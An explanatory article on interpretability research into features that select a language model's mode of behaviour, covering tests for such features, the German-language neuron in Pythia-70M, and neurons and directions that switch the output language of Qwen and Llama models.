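# Features that select a language model's mode of behaviour

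## What a mode-selecting feature is and how one is tested

A mode-selecting feature is a small part of a language model's internal state whose value decides which family of outputs, or *mode*, the model produces. The same model can write German or English, Python or prose, the user's turn in a conversation or the assistant's, and the lines of a helpful character or a malicious one. Outputs in the same mode share a setting, such as the language, even when their content differs. If one number inside the model held that setting, changing it would change everything the model wrote afterwards, as caps lock changes every letter that follows. Researchers look for these features to understand how models work, and because monitoring a single number that indicates the mode would take little compute.

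### The parts of a model

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It writes by picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the computation. Almost all current models are *transformers*, which do this computation in a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's information separately.

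Between layers the model carries one long vector per token, the *residual stream*. Both parts of every layer read from this vector and add their output to it, so that after layer *i* the vector is

*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *f*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the output of the attention part and *f*ᵢ that of the feed-forward part. Whatever an early layer adds stays available to all the later ones unless one of them cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of models, describe the stream as a shared communication channel. For a switch this matters a good deal, since one early component can set the mode and every later component can read it.

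A *neuron* is one unit of a feed-forward layer. For each token, it computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026) describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, because the context determines how much of the vector is added.

A *direction* is a fixed vector in the space of the model's internal states that researchers treat as representing one property. The *projection* is the dot product of the current state with that direction, and it gives one number per token for how strongly the property is present. The architecture doesn't favour any axis of the residual stream, so a property such as "this text is in German" may lie along any direction. An early example of a single direction tied to a broad behaviour is the refusal direction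 of 2024, which can be used to steer a model towards or away from refusing requests. Barez and colleagues caution that refusal may also have other representations.

Inside a feed-forward layer the axes do matter, because each neuron's value passes separately through a nonlinear function. Even so, many researchers gave up on neurons as units of analysis, having found that a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Their leading explanation was *superposition*: a model represents more properties than it has dimensions, and the properties have to share. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that tries to undo the sharing. It takes the model's state *h*, computes a long list *z* of activations, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds *h* as a sum *D*(*z*) of directions from a large dictionary. Its training minimises

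‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁

where the left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction and the other penalises the use of many dictionary entries. Each entry, with its own direction and activation, is an *SAE feature*.

### Reading the state and changing it

A *probe* is a simple classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to read a property from the model's internal state. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used probes restricted to a few neurons each, sometimes just one, to look for more than 100 properties in seven models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, it found single neurons that seemed to represent broad context, such as the text being Python code. Such neurons, like one for German text in a small model, are obvious candidates for mode-selecting features.

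Unlike probing, the remaining methods change something in the model and measure the effect on its output. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, usually by fixing its activation at its average over many texts. Fixing it at zero is simpler but can put the model in a state that it never reaches in ordinary use. *Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another run. For example, a researcher might record a neuron's value on a German sentence, insert that value while the model runs on an English sentence, and see whether German words become more likely. Barez and colleagues define the effect of a patch as *M*(original run) − *M*(patched run), where *M* is a score for the output, such as how strongly the model favours one word over another. *Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the model's state while it runs.

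### Five tests

Five tests separate a mode-selecting feature from one that merely accompanies a mode.

1. *Discrimination*: the feature's value tells the modes apart, on fresh text as well as on the text that researchers used to find it.
2. *Control*: changing the value changes the mode. Ideally this works both ways, so that removing the feature takes the model out of the mode and inserting it puts the model in.
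3. *Compactness*: the feature is one neuron, one direction or a small set of either.
4. *Breadth*: the change moves a whole family of outputs, across topics and phrasings, and not one favourite word.
5. *Downstream use*: later components depend on the value, and treat their other inputs differently according to what it is.

Compactness is a matter of degree. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B account almost completely for its choice between singular and plural verbs on a standard set of sentences. These neurons are a tiny fraction of the model, but still a large number for switching between two options.

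The breadth requirement rules out many features that otherwise look impressive. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a related Llama model that promotes the token "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron is compact and has a clear effect on the output, but it promotes a single name rather than a setting that a family of outputs could share.

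### A gate in numbers

Downstream use is the hardest of the five to picture, and a toy example helps. Suppose a late neuron should promote talk of bakeries when the word "pain" appears in French, where it means bread, and should stay silent when the same word appears in English. Let *e* be 1 if the last word was "pain" and 0 otherwise. Let *m* be 1 if the text is French and 0 if it is English. The neuron computes

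ReLU(*e* + *m* − 1.5)

where ReLU is the function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

| Evidence for the phrase, *e* | Mode, *m* | *e* + *m* − 1.5 | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 |

The neuron fires only when both its own evidence, *e*, and the mode input, *m*, are present. This arrangement is called *gating*. Thousands of neurons could share the same *m*, each with a different phrase as its *e*.

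Ablating *m* replaces it with its average, which is 0.5 if half of all the text is French. On French text with the word "pain", the sum is then 1 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 0. The bakery neuron and every other neuron that shares the gate go silent, although their evidence is intact. An experimenter hopes to see this kind of wide failure, across phrases that share only their language. By contrast, a direction could feed straight into the output and make all French words a little likelier. Turning it up would also produce French, so it might pass the control test, but it wouldn't change how later neurons respond to their own evidence.

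### What a probe can miss

The toy model could have another variable, *c*, that equals *m* on every token but is not an input to any later neuron. A probe on *c* would identify French text without error, but setting *c* to a different value would not change the output.

Real models contain variables like this. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) examines small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, a task with a known correct method. Probes could read three quantities from the models' states: the depth of nesting, a distance in the tree of brackets, and which open bracket has to close next. Ablating the parts of the residual stream that carried depth or distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking the attention link that supplied the next bracket to close made performance collapse. Probes alone would not have shown this difference,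 and all three quantities would have seemed to be part of the mechanism.

The same gap appears with a property that matters for safety. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks down a probe that uses a language model's state to tell whether a statement is true into SAE features. The features most closely aligned with the probe's direction were poor guides to what the model used. Features chosen for both their alignment and how active they were changed the model's behaviour nearly three times as often, but still in only 17.6% of cases.

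A feature can also score highly because it tracks a different property from the one being tested. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a search for a "politician" feature. If all the comparison texts are names of people outside politics, the probe may find a feature for political content in general. If they are random words, it may find a feature for people. The same mistake can happen with modes, because German text differs from English text in its letters, word lengths and often subject matter. Averaging activations over a whole passage, a common way to probe for language, increases the risk because the average cannot distinguish a feature for French from one that fires only on French nouns.

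A weak probe result doesn't rule a feature out either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that, in image models that count objects, probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer states, yet patching those states flipped the model's answer. Discrimination is therefore a useful but imperfect way to find candidate features.

### What steering can and cannot establish

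Steering intervenes on the feature directly, but it can mislead when it pushes *m* beyond its natural range. In the toy gate, setting *m* = 2 with no "pain" anywhere in the text gives 0 + 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so the neuron still promotes bakery-related words. The effect seems related to French, but it comes from putting the model in a state that no real text produces.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how far this happens. They gave models prompts with ten worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish, but scrambled the answers so that the examples no longer showed the task. When they added a steering vector, built from the outputs of certain attention components on correctly ordered prompts, the models often did the task anyway. They compared the gain from steering with the gain from copying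 in the state from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. Steering achieved 82% of that gain for translation in a Llama model and 54% for putting verbs into the past tense in Alibaba's Qwen.

However, the vectors were 26 times as long in Llama, and 77 times as long in Qwen, as the typical difference between the model's state on a scrambled prompt and on a correct one. When shortened to the length of that natural difference, they achieved less than 2% of the gain. In Qwen, several vectors built for other purposes worked about as well as the intended one once they had the same length, while in Llama only the intended one worked. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, picked because steering worked well there, and the natural state may depend on several layers at once. Still, their result shows why successful steering is evidence only that a feature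 can force a mode, not that the model ordinarily uses that feature to set it. Evidence of ordinary use has to come from changes of natural size, from ablation, and from comparison with other directions of equal length.

The same paper also contains a case that passes. Shih and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped the model's internal value for that bit without changing the written token. The model then applied the next move to the flipped value in 80% of trials on one version of the task and 91% on another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they swapped in a different move, the result changed accordingly, so the edit had supplied a state for later computation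 rather than just making a particular answer more likely.

One or two directions in a 3,584-dimensional space were enough for the whole effect. The path from those directions to the answer varied more. In one version, a single attention link carried 94% of the effect. In the other, no single component accounted for more than 24%, so a compact switch can still act through many components.

### Why compact switches might exist, and why they might not

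We might expect models to have mode-selecting features because they save computation. Much of what a model does in its later layers depends on context that was already clear in earlier ones, such as the language, the format and who is speaking. If one component computes this and writes it into the residual stream, every later component can use it by reading one extra input. Without a shared variable, each of thousands of neurons would have to compute the language again from the surrounding words.

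But training rewards correct predictions, so a model need not store the mode in a single feature. Suppose the bakery neuron reads two copies of the mode, *m*₁ and *m*₂, and computes ReLU(*e* + 0.75*m*₁ + 0.75*m*₂ − 1.5). On the French word "pain" it gives 1. With one copy ablated it still gives 0.25, so an experimenter who ablates each copy in turn will conclude that neither is a switch. Barez and colleagues report that redundant pathways are common in real models, and that the set of components researchers identify for a behaviour typically explains 60 to 80% of it. If the mode were spread over ten copies, or a hundred weak hints, no single feature would act as a switch.

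Work from autumn 2026 makes single neurons a more promising place to look for mode-selecting features. In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay for the interpretability company Goodfire, estimated that about 90% of neuron poles in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of the neurons it examined. Cammarata calls the argument a working hypothesis and says that the 90% figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the argument, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

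Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the stream rather than what makes it fire. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. However, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, and most of those neurons represented something related to the fact. Information can therefore be easy to read and still be spread across many neurons, and no single neuron would switch a mode stored that way.

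Researchers also disagree about how many neurons a model needs at once. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in the specialised blocks of a newer Qwen model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. (They use "mode" differently, to mean one of a single neuron's several functions.) In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000.

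That count covers everything the model does with a token, most of which concerns content. A model could need 286,000 neurons to continue a German sentence about tax law, whether it represents "German" in one of them or in 5,000, so counting active neurons doesn't show how many represent the language. A more direct test is to ablate the candidate and check whether the model stops writing German, though this can fail if the model has a second copy.

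## The German neuron in a small language model

The clearest known gate in a language model depends on one neuron that responds to German text. The neuron is in Pythia-70M, which has six layers and 70 million parameters and was tiny even in 2023, when researchers worked out what the neuron does. The model is one of the smallest in a family that the research group EleutherAI released for study, along with copies saved at many points in training. The evidence is still the standard for judging other cases, because the researchers examined the neuron and the later components that depend on it, and followed both through training.

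### Neurons that respond to one language

Gurnee and colleagues found the neuron while searching for features represented by single neurons. To look for language neurons, they took European Parliament transcripts in nine languages, averaged each neuron's activation over a passage, and checked how well this average separated one language from the other eight. Because such averages can mislead, they then recorded the activations on every token. Some neurons were active almost only on text in one language.

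The match was not exact, because the French neuron also fired on French names in non-French text. All the transcripts record parliamentary debates, so a probe could have found a feature for a style or topic rather than a language.

Most features in a language model have to share neurons. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a model might reserve a whole neuron for a language because the language is present at the same time as almost everything else in a sentence, so sharing would cause constant interference. Two phrases can share neurons fairly safely because they never end on the same token, and the model only has to tell which one is present. A dedicated neuron could also help later neurons interpret ambiguous words such as "die", which is a verb in English and an article in German.

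### Removing the neuron

*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) analyses the German neuron, which is neuron 669 in layer 3 (L3N669). Layers are numbered from 0, so two of the model's six layers come after it.

They began with discrimination. They collected 10,000 of the neuron's activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, fitted a threshold to 16,000 of them, and tested it on the other 4,000. A classifier with a single input can do little work of its own, so a good score means that the neuron's value already separates the languages. The score was

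F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

where the precision *P* is the share of activations labelled German that really came from German text, and the recall *R* is the share of German activations that the classifier caught. L3N669 reached 0.97, where 1 is perfect. If both kinds of error are equally common, that is about three mistakes in a hundred.

Quirke and colleagues tested whether the model used the neuron by fixing its activation at its average on English text. The rest of the model then received a value typical of English even on German text. An average over both languages would have left half of the signal in place, like *m* = 0.5 in the toy gate of the previous section. With the neuron fixed, the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) rose by more than 10% on German text, which is a lot for one neuron out of 12,288.

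### Two routes to the output

Loss could rise even if the neuron only made German words more likely, so the rise doesn't show that the neuron is a gate. To distinguish these possibilities, Quirke and colleagues split the neuron's influence into two parts. Its *direct effect* passes from the residual stream to the output, bypassing all later layers. Its *indirect effect* comes from how later layers respond to it.

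Patching can separate the neuron's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later layers. To measure the direct effect, the researchers ran the model normally and stored the activations of all the later layers. Then they ran it again with the neuron ablated and put the stored activations back in. This kept the later layers' activations the same as in the normal run, so any change in the output came by the direct route. To measure the indirect effect, they stored the later layers' activations from a run with the neuron ablated and inserted them into a run with the neuron intact.

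Suppose the correct next token gets 1 point directly from the German neuron and 3 points from a later phrase detector that fires only if the German neuron is active.

| Run | Neuron's value on the direct route | Neuron's value that later layers respond to | Points for the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | German | German | 4 |
| Direct route ablated | English average | German | 3 |
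| Indirect route ablated | German | English average | 1 |
| Neuron fully ablated | English average | English average | 0 |

The direct effect is 4 − 3 = 1 and the indirect effect is 4 − 1 = 3, which add up to the total of 4. With real losses, the two effects may not add up to the total, because loss isn't a linear function of such points.

On ordinary German text, both effects of L3N669 were large. The direct effect follows from the model's weights. The dot product *w* · *u*ᵥ measures how strongly the neuron directly promotes or suppresses token *v*, where *w* is the vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream and *u*ᵥ is the token's output vector. Quirke and colleagues computed it for 188 tokens that are frequent in German but not in English, and for 188 with the opposite pattern. The neuron strongly promoted the German tokens, while its average direct effect on the English ones was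 close to zero.

The indirect effect works through neurons in the later layers, which detect the start of a common German sequence and promote its next token only if L3N669 is active. Quirke and colleagues call these sequences *contextual n-grams* (an n-gram is a run of *n* tokens) and studied 189 of them, each three tokens long. To confirm that three tokens were enough, they placed each sequence after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent in German, so the preceding text made no sense but was still recognisably German. In the fully trained model, removing L3N669 more than doubled the loss on the 189 sequences, mostly through the indirect effect.

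Quirke and colleagues kept only sequences that the intact model predicted well, that it predicted much worse when they ablated the neuron, and in which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one. The resulting 189 sequences show that the gate exists and how it works, but because of this selection they don't show what share of German phrases depends on it. The researchers make no claim about n-grams in general, and they leave open whether the neuron also takes part in other circuits.

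A single neuron encodes the language side of the gate, but the phrase detectors on the other side don't correspond to single neurons in the later layers. A shared language variable should produce this arrangement.

### The parts came before the gate

We might expect the German neuron and the phrase detectors to develop together, since each seems to depend on the other. Quirke and colleagues checked this by repeating their measurements on checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training and numbered in order.

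Around checkpoint 10, the model's predictions improved suddenly on English, German and nearly all of the 189 sequences. L3N669 began to detect German in the same period, reaching an F1 score of 0.9 by checkpoint 13 and 0.97 by checkpoint 30. But the model still barely relied on the neuron at checkpoint 20, when ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, compared with more than 10% at checkpoint 100. Until about checkpoint 30, the model also predicted the 189 sequences almost as well without the neuron. It then gradually came to rely on the neuron more to predict them through the rest of training.

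Quirke and colleagues call the result a *second-order circuit*, meaning one built from parts that already existed and worked separately. At first the phrase detectors responded only to their own evidence (*e* in the toy gate), and the mode input *m* came later. The selection of sequences probably exaggerates the change, because sequences chosen for strong dependence in the finished model will tend to look less dependent at any other time. The figures for German text as a whole don't have this problem, and they show the same slow growth.

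The early dates are less certain than the later ones because the matrix that converts a model's final state into token scores is itself still being trained (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *Learning to Read Out*). At step 512 in the training of Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the final state could tell singular from plural subjects almost perfectly, while the model still chose between verb forms at chance. The German phrase detectors may likewise have existed for a while before the model's predictions improved. In the Pythia models, the matrix changes most between steps 512 and 1,600 of 143,000, so this doesn't affect the date of the gate, which formed much later.

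Quirke and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate warm-up, a period at the start of training when the size of the updates gradually rises, also contributed to the sudden jump around checkpoint 10. When He and colleagues halved the warm-up for a 31-million-parameter model, the features of its output matrix developed on the same schedule as before. This is weak evidence against the warm-up explanation, but it comes from a single run that didn't involve German.

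### 229 detectors

L3N669 was one of many neurons that detected German during training. Quirke and colleagues searched all the checkpoints and found 229 neurons, nearly 2% of those in the model, that reached an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point. Most of them appeared around checkpoint 10 and lost their accuracy within about five checkpoints. Researchers had earlier seen a similar rise and fall in image classifiers, among neurons that respond to one class of picture.

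The researchers ablated each of the 229 neurons individually at intervals throughout training. Removing most of them did not noticeably worsen the model's predictions on German or English text, and none mattered as much as L3N669. A neuron that detects German well therefore often has little effect on the model's predictions. Selecting every neuron with a score above 0.85 would have produced more than 200 candidates, nearly all of them irrelevant to those predictions. Choosing the neuron with the highest score would have worked here, since L3N669 was also the best detector, but even this neuron identified German reliably long before the model made much use of it.

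Around checkpoint 10, redundant copies of the signal may have hidden the effect of removing any one neuron. That can't be the explanation in the finished model, where most of the 229 neurons no longer detect German well.

It is unknown why the model learned so many detectors and then dropped them. This process may leave leftover neurons in the model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) found many neurons that seemed to duplicate each other, and considered whether some were remnants from earlier in training. Few had nearly identical weights, so they leaned towards other explanations, such as that the apparent duplicates respond to different rare features.

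### A gate without an obvious benefit

The gate's late appearance is puzzling because the model could already predict the 189 sequences. The model's loss on them improved only marginally after checkpoint 10, so the gate didn't noticeably help the model predict the phrases it controls.

Quirke and colleagues speculate that the German neuron reduces interference, but they did not test this. The model probably stores phrases in superposition, so unrelated text can partly activate the representation of a German phrase. A detector that also requires the German neuron to be active does not activate in such cases. If this is right, the benefit should appear mainly on text that isn't German, and it may be too small or too scattered to see in the average loss.

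The gradual change is also hard to reconcile with the quantization model, which holds that every ability of a language model breaks down into small parts, each learned in a short burst. The German neuron and the phrase detectors fit this description, but the link between them doesn't. Quirke and colleagues don't call the theory false, but they think that circuits which only rearrange existing components may form differently from those that directly improve predictions.

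### Beyond one small model

Research on other models has confirmed parts of this account, but none of the studies below reproduces the whole chain from detector to gated phrases. Detection has the broadest support. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared five copies of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that differed only in their random starting point. They ran 100 million tokens through the copies and looked for neurons that fired on the same inputs in every one. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in the medium-sized version met their threshold, but several of these were consistently active on text in languages other than English. This shows that language neurons are not an accident of one training run. The study didn't test whether later neurons depend on them.

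A single neuron's control over French nearly disappeared in a larger model. Gurnee and colleagues fixed single French neurons at zero and measured the loss on French text. It rose by 8% in Pythia-70M but by only 0.2% in Pythia-6.9B, which is itself modest in size today. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, and removing one raised the loss by 40 times less. It may have several French neurons that compensate when one is removed, or it may represent the language mostly in combinations of neurons. Ablating one neuron can't distinguish between these explanations.

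Somewhat larger models show similar changes during training, though in grammar rather than in how they handle different languages. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed how Pythia-1B and ten versions of Pythia-410M match verbs to singular and plural subjects. All of them learned the task within the first 2% of training, and their performance then stayed roughly stable while the mechanism kept changing. The models came to rely on fewer neurons, and different attention heads began carrying the subject's number to the verb. By the end, ablating 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1B removed 78% of its preference for the correct verb. The causes of this reorganisation and of the German gate are both unclear.

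Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, found a similar order of events for about 50 long-lived SAE features in each of two Pythia models. After 1,000 training steps, what these features responded to had largely settled, but the directions they wrote into the residual stream were still almost unrelated to their final ones. In the 160-million-parameter model, removing the features together did more damage as training continued, much as removing L3N669 did. These features represent things like word structure and discourse markers, so the findings show that detection can come before use, but they don't show that larger models have language gates.

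The experiments also can't separate recognising German from choosing to write it, and a larger model alone wouldn't change that. Pythia-70M is a *base model*, trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions, so when it continues a German speech, it should write in the same language it reads. A chat model asked in English to answer in German has to choose a language that it isn't reading. Quirke and colleagues removed the German signal from German text, but they did not add it to English text to see whether the model would switch. By the tests of the previous section, L3N669 is strong on discrimination, compactness and downstream use, but has passed only half of the control test.

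## Choosing the output language in current models

The German neuron in Pythia-70M helps the model continue text that is already in German, but a chat model may also have to choose which language to write. In 2026, several groups looked for the features behind this choice, mostly in open models with a few billion parameters. One study made a model write in Chinese using a single neuron, and another did so using a single direction. A third found hundreds of neurons that track language, but none that controls the output language on its own.

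### How researchers find language features

Researchers often start from one of two scores, one for neurons and one for SAE features. The neuron score dates from 2024, when Tang, Luo and colleagues introduced *language activation probability entropy* (LAPE) in *Language-Specific Neurons*. For each language *k*, they measure *r*ₖ, the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation is positive. They then divide these shares by their sum, which gives *p*ₖ, and compute

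LAPE = −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ

A low score means that the neuron is active mainly in a few languages. A neuron that is active on 90% of French tokens and 5% of tokens in each of two other languages scores 0.39, while one that is equally active in all three scores 1.10.

LAPE uses only the sign of the activation. If a neuron's value is always near 1 on English text and near 3 on everything else, the value identifies English perfectly, but LAPE gives the neuron the worst possible score because it is always active. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) replaces the sign with the whole distribution of values. For each pair of languages it computes the overlap

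∫ min(*f*ₖ(*v*), *f*ⱼ(*v*)) d*v*

where *f*ₖ(*v*) is the density of activation value *v* on text in language *k*. The overlap is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they share no values. The method selects neurons for which one language, or a small group of languages, overlaps little with all the others.

This change matters most for English. The study replaced the activations of each language's neurons in Llama 3.1 8B with their average over the other languages. Replacing the neurons that LAPE assigns to English did not measurably worsen the model's predictions on English text, but replacing the English neurons found by the new method raised the loss on English Wikipedia articles by 1.47. Between 63% and 72% of the new method's English neurons have a negative average activation on English text, so LAPE treats them as mostly inactive there.

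The score for SAE features comes from Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. It is a subtraction:

score = (mean activation in the language) − (mean activation in the other languages)

A feature that averages 4 on French text and 0.2 on other text scores 3.8 for French. Unlike LAPE, this score accounts for the size of the activation, but it also depends on the feature's scale. A feature that averages 40 on French text and 30 on other text scores 10, although it is a worse indicator of French than the first feature.

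Both scores measure only discrimination, because they describe how a feature responds to text that the model reads. Both also use a language as the unit, which may be wrong for Chinese. In Llama 3.1 8B, 93.3% of the neurons that the overlap method linked to Chinese were shared with at least one other language, most often Japanese. Replacing the activations of 232 neurons shared by only these two languages raised the loss on Wikipedia text by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The two languages share many written characters, so these neurons may represent the script as much as the language.

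### One neuron that forces Chinese

*Leverage Is Not Reach* (Liu, 2026) reports the strongest result for a single neuron. The neuron is number 347 in layer 25 (L25/F347) of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers and 350,208 neurons. When Liu subtracted a large enough multiple of the neuron's vector from the residual stream, the model answered all 12 English test prompts in Chinese. For example, it answered "What is a computer?" by explaining in Chinese that a computer is a tool for performing tasks electronically.

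The neuron also overrode explicit instructions. Liu tried three kinds of prompt: a plain English question, an English question about a Chinese topic, and an English question with an instruction to answer only in English. The model switched to Chinese every time with the intervention and never without it.

Any sufficiently large disturbance might make a bilingual model change language, so Liu repeated the experiment with ten random neurons from the same layer, matched for how strongly they could push the model's state. With each one, the model kept writing fluent English instead of switching to Chinese. This control is important because Shih and colleagues found that several unrelated vectors steered another Qwen model about as well as the intended one. But ten neurons are a small sample, and by Liu's confidence interval, up to 28% of the neurons in the layer could have a similar effect.

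Ranking neurons by gradient, a common way to find important ones, would have missed L25/F347. The gradient estimates how a tiny change in a neuron's activation would affect the output, and L25/F347 ranks in the bottom few percent because small changes to it do almost nothing. The output language switches only when the change is large enough. Liu found the neuron by comparing activations on contrasting prompts and then testing candidates directly. This approach doesn't find a neuron for every mode, and a search for one that turns prose into JSON failed.

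### How large the push has to be

Researchers often steer a model by adding a fixed multiple of a vector, but the same multiple can be negligible in one layer and destructive in another. Liu's formula puts these multiples, or doses, on a common scale. If *r* is the residual stream at the neuron's layer and *v* is the vector that the neuron adds to it, a dose *t* changes the state to *r* + *tv*. Later layers rescale the state to a standard length before they use it, so the dose's effect depends on how far it turns the state towards *v*. The *alignment* is the cosine of the angle between the new state and *v*.

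Before the intervention, *r* and *v* are usually almost perpendicular. The old state and the dose then form the two short sides of a right triangle, with lengths |*r*| and *t*|*v*|, and the new state is the long side. This gives

*B* = |*r*| / |*v*|

*g* = *t* / *B*

alignment = *g* / √(1 + *g*²)

*B* is the dose at which the neuron's contribution has the same length as the rest of the state. In tests on six models, the measured alignment matched the formula to two decimal places.

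Suppose |*r*| = 100 and |*v*| = 2, so *B* = 50. Suppose also that the language switches at an alignment of 0.3 and the text becomes incoherent when the dose reaches 1.5 times *B*.

| Dose, *t* | *g* | Alignment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | English |
| 16 | 0.32 | 0.30 | Switch to Chinese |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.71 | Chinese |
| 75 | 1.50 | 0.83 | Collapse into repetition |

Liu calls the range between the switch and the collapse the *control window*. A neuron can steer the model coherently only if the switch to the new behaviour happens at a lower alignment than the collapse of the text. Liu acknowledges that this is close to a definition. The empirical part is that the collapse point can be estimated in advance from the model's weights and one ordinary run, while the switch point still has to be measured.

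For L25/F347, the measured trigger is 0.32 and the collapse point 0.84. The formula converts these to *g* = 0.34 and *g* = 1.55, so the window is wide: the dose that ruins the text is more than four times the dose that switches the language. (These figures give sizes without a sign. For this neuron the dose has to be negative: subtracting its vector produces Chinese, and adding it doesn't.)

Text can also collapse before the dose reaches the trigger, which leaves no window. Liu measured the *collapse coefficient*, the value of *g* at which the text collapses, with 24 random neurons in each of eight models. It averaged between 1.37 and 1.79 in seven of the models, but only 0.31 in Gemma 3 4B. With *B* = 50, text from the Gemma model would collapse at a dose of 15.5, just before a trigger at an alignment of 0.3. Gemma also rescales the output of each feed-forward part before adding it to the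 stream, which kept the four neurons that Liu tested from reaching an alignment above 0.19, however high their activations were set. A neuron's effect on the output therefore depends on the surrounding architecture as well as on what the neuron represents.

A weaker push can still change the output language if the model writes for long enough. At an alignment of 0.20, it took 96 tokens for half of the prompts to switch to Chinese. At 0.28 and above, half had switched by the first token, and below about 0.18 the switch did not happen. The alignment needed for a switch therefore depends on the length of the output, and a test that checked only the first few words would miss the slow switches.

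### Hundreds of language neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for language neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and got a very different result. They asked the model for the opposites of six words, such as "big" and "cold", in each of nine languages. For each of the 54 prompts, they estimated how much every neuron contributed to the scores of the most likely next tokens. They then computed the share of comparisons in which a neuron contributed more to a random prompt in one language than to a random prompt in any other. A share of 0.5 means the neuron doesn't distinguish that language from the others, and they kept neurons with a share of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1.

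Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded language. They were spread throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers. The researchers found no neuron that controlled the output language by itself, and they suggest that many of the language neurons do narrower jobs, such as producing one part of speech in one language.

Some of the neurons are specific and powerful but are not switches. One of them contributed about 24% of the score on Hindi prompts and nothing on the others. It can promote Hindi tokens directly, but unlike the German neuron in Pythia-70M, it can't cause later neurons to process their input as Hindi, because it is in layer 31, the model's last layer.

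The hundreds of neurons counted probably include some that track something other than the language. Each language had only six prompts, which shared much of their wording, so a neuron that responds to one repeated word would look like a perfect language neuron. One of the highest-scoring English neurons, in the first layer, appears to respond to the word "Answer", which was part of the prompt format. The prompts and answers were also in the same language, so the experiment could not show whether a neuron tracks the language of the prompt or selects the language of the answer.

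The studies by Liu and by Arora and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. They used different models and asked different questions. Arora and colleagues estimated what each neuron contributes in an ordinary run, while Liu measured what one neuron can do when pushed much harder. The contribution estimates also rely on a form of gradient, which could give a low rank to a neuron like L25/F347, although Liu showed this only for a simple gradient, and Arora and colleagues used a more refined method. Llama could therefore have such a neuron without it appearing in their list. A model could also spread its ordinary choice of language over hundreds of neurons and still have one that can override them all.

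### One direction, in three models out of 19

A direction in the residual stream can be compact even if many neurons contribute to it. In an earlier paper, *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) tested this with a direction taken directly from the model's output weights. They averaged the vectors the model uses to score five common Chinese characters, did the same for five common English words, and used the difference between the averages as the direction. At each generation step, they added a multiple of it to the latest token's state in one chosen layer.

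*Direction injection* switched Qwen3-4B from English to Chinese on 99.1% of 580 prompts from standard tests of knowledge, mathematics, conversation and programming. An answer counted as a switch only if it contained more than ten Chinese characters and was fluent and factually correct. Qwen2.5-3B reached 99.0%. The effect set in sharply, beginning at a strength of about 30 and levelling off above 40. Language was the only behaviour tested that responded to this kind of injection.

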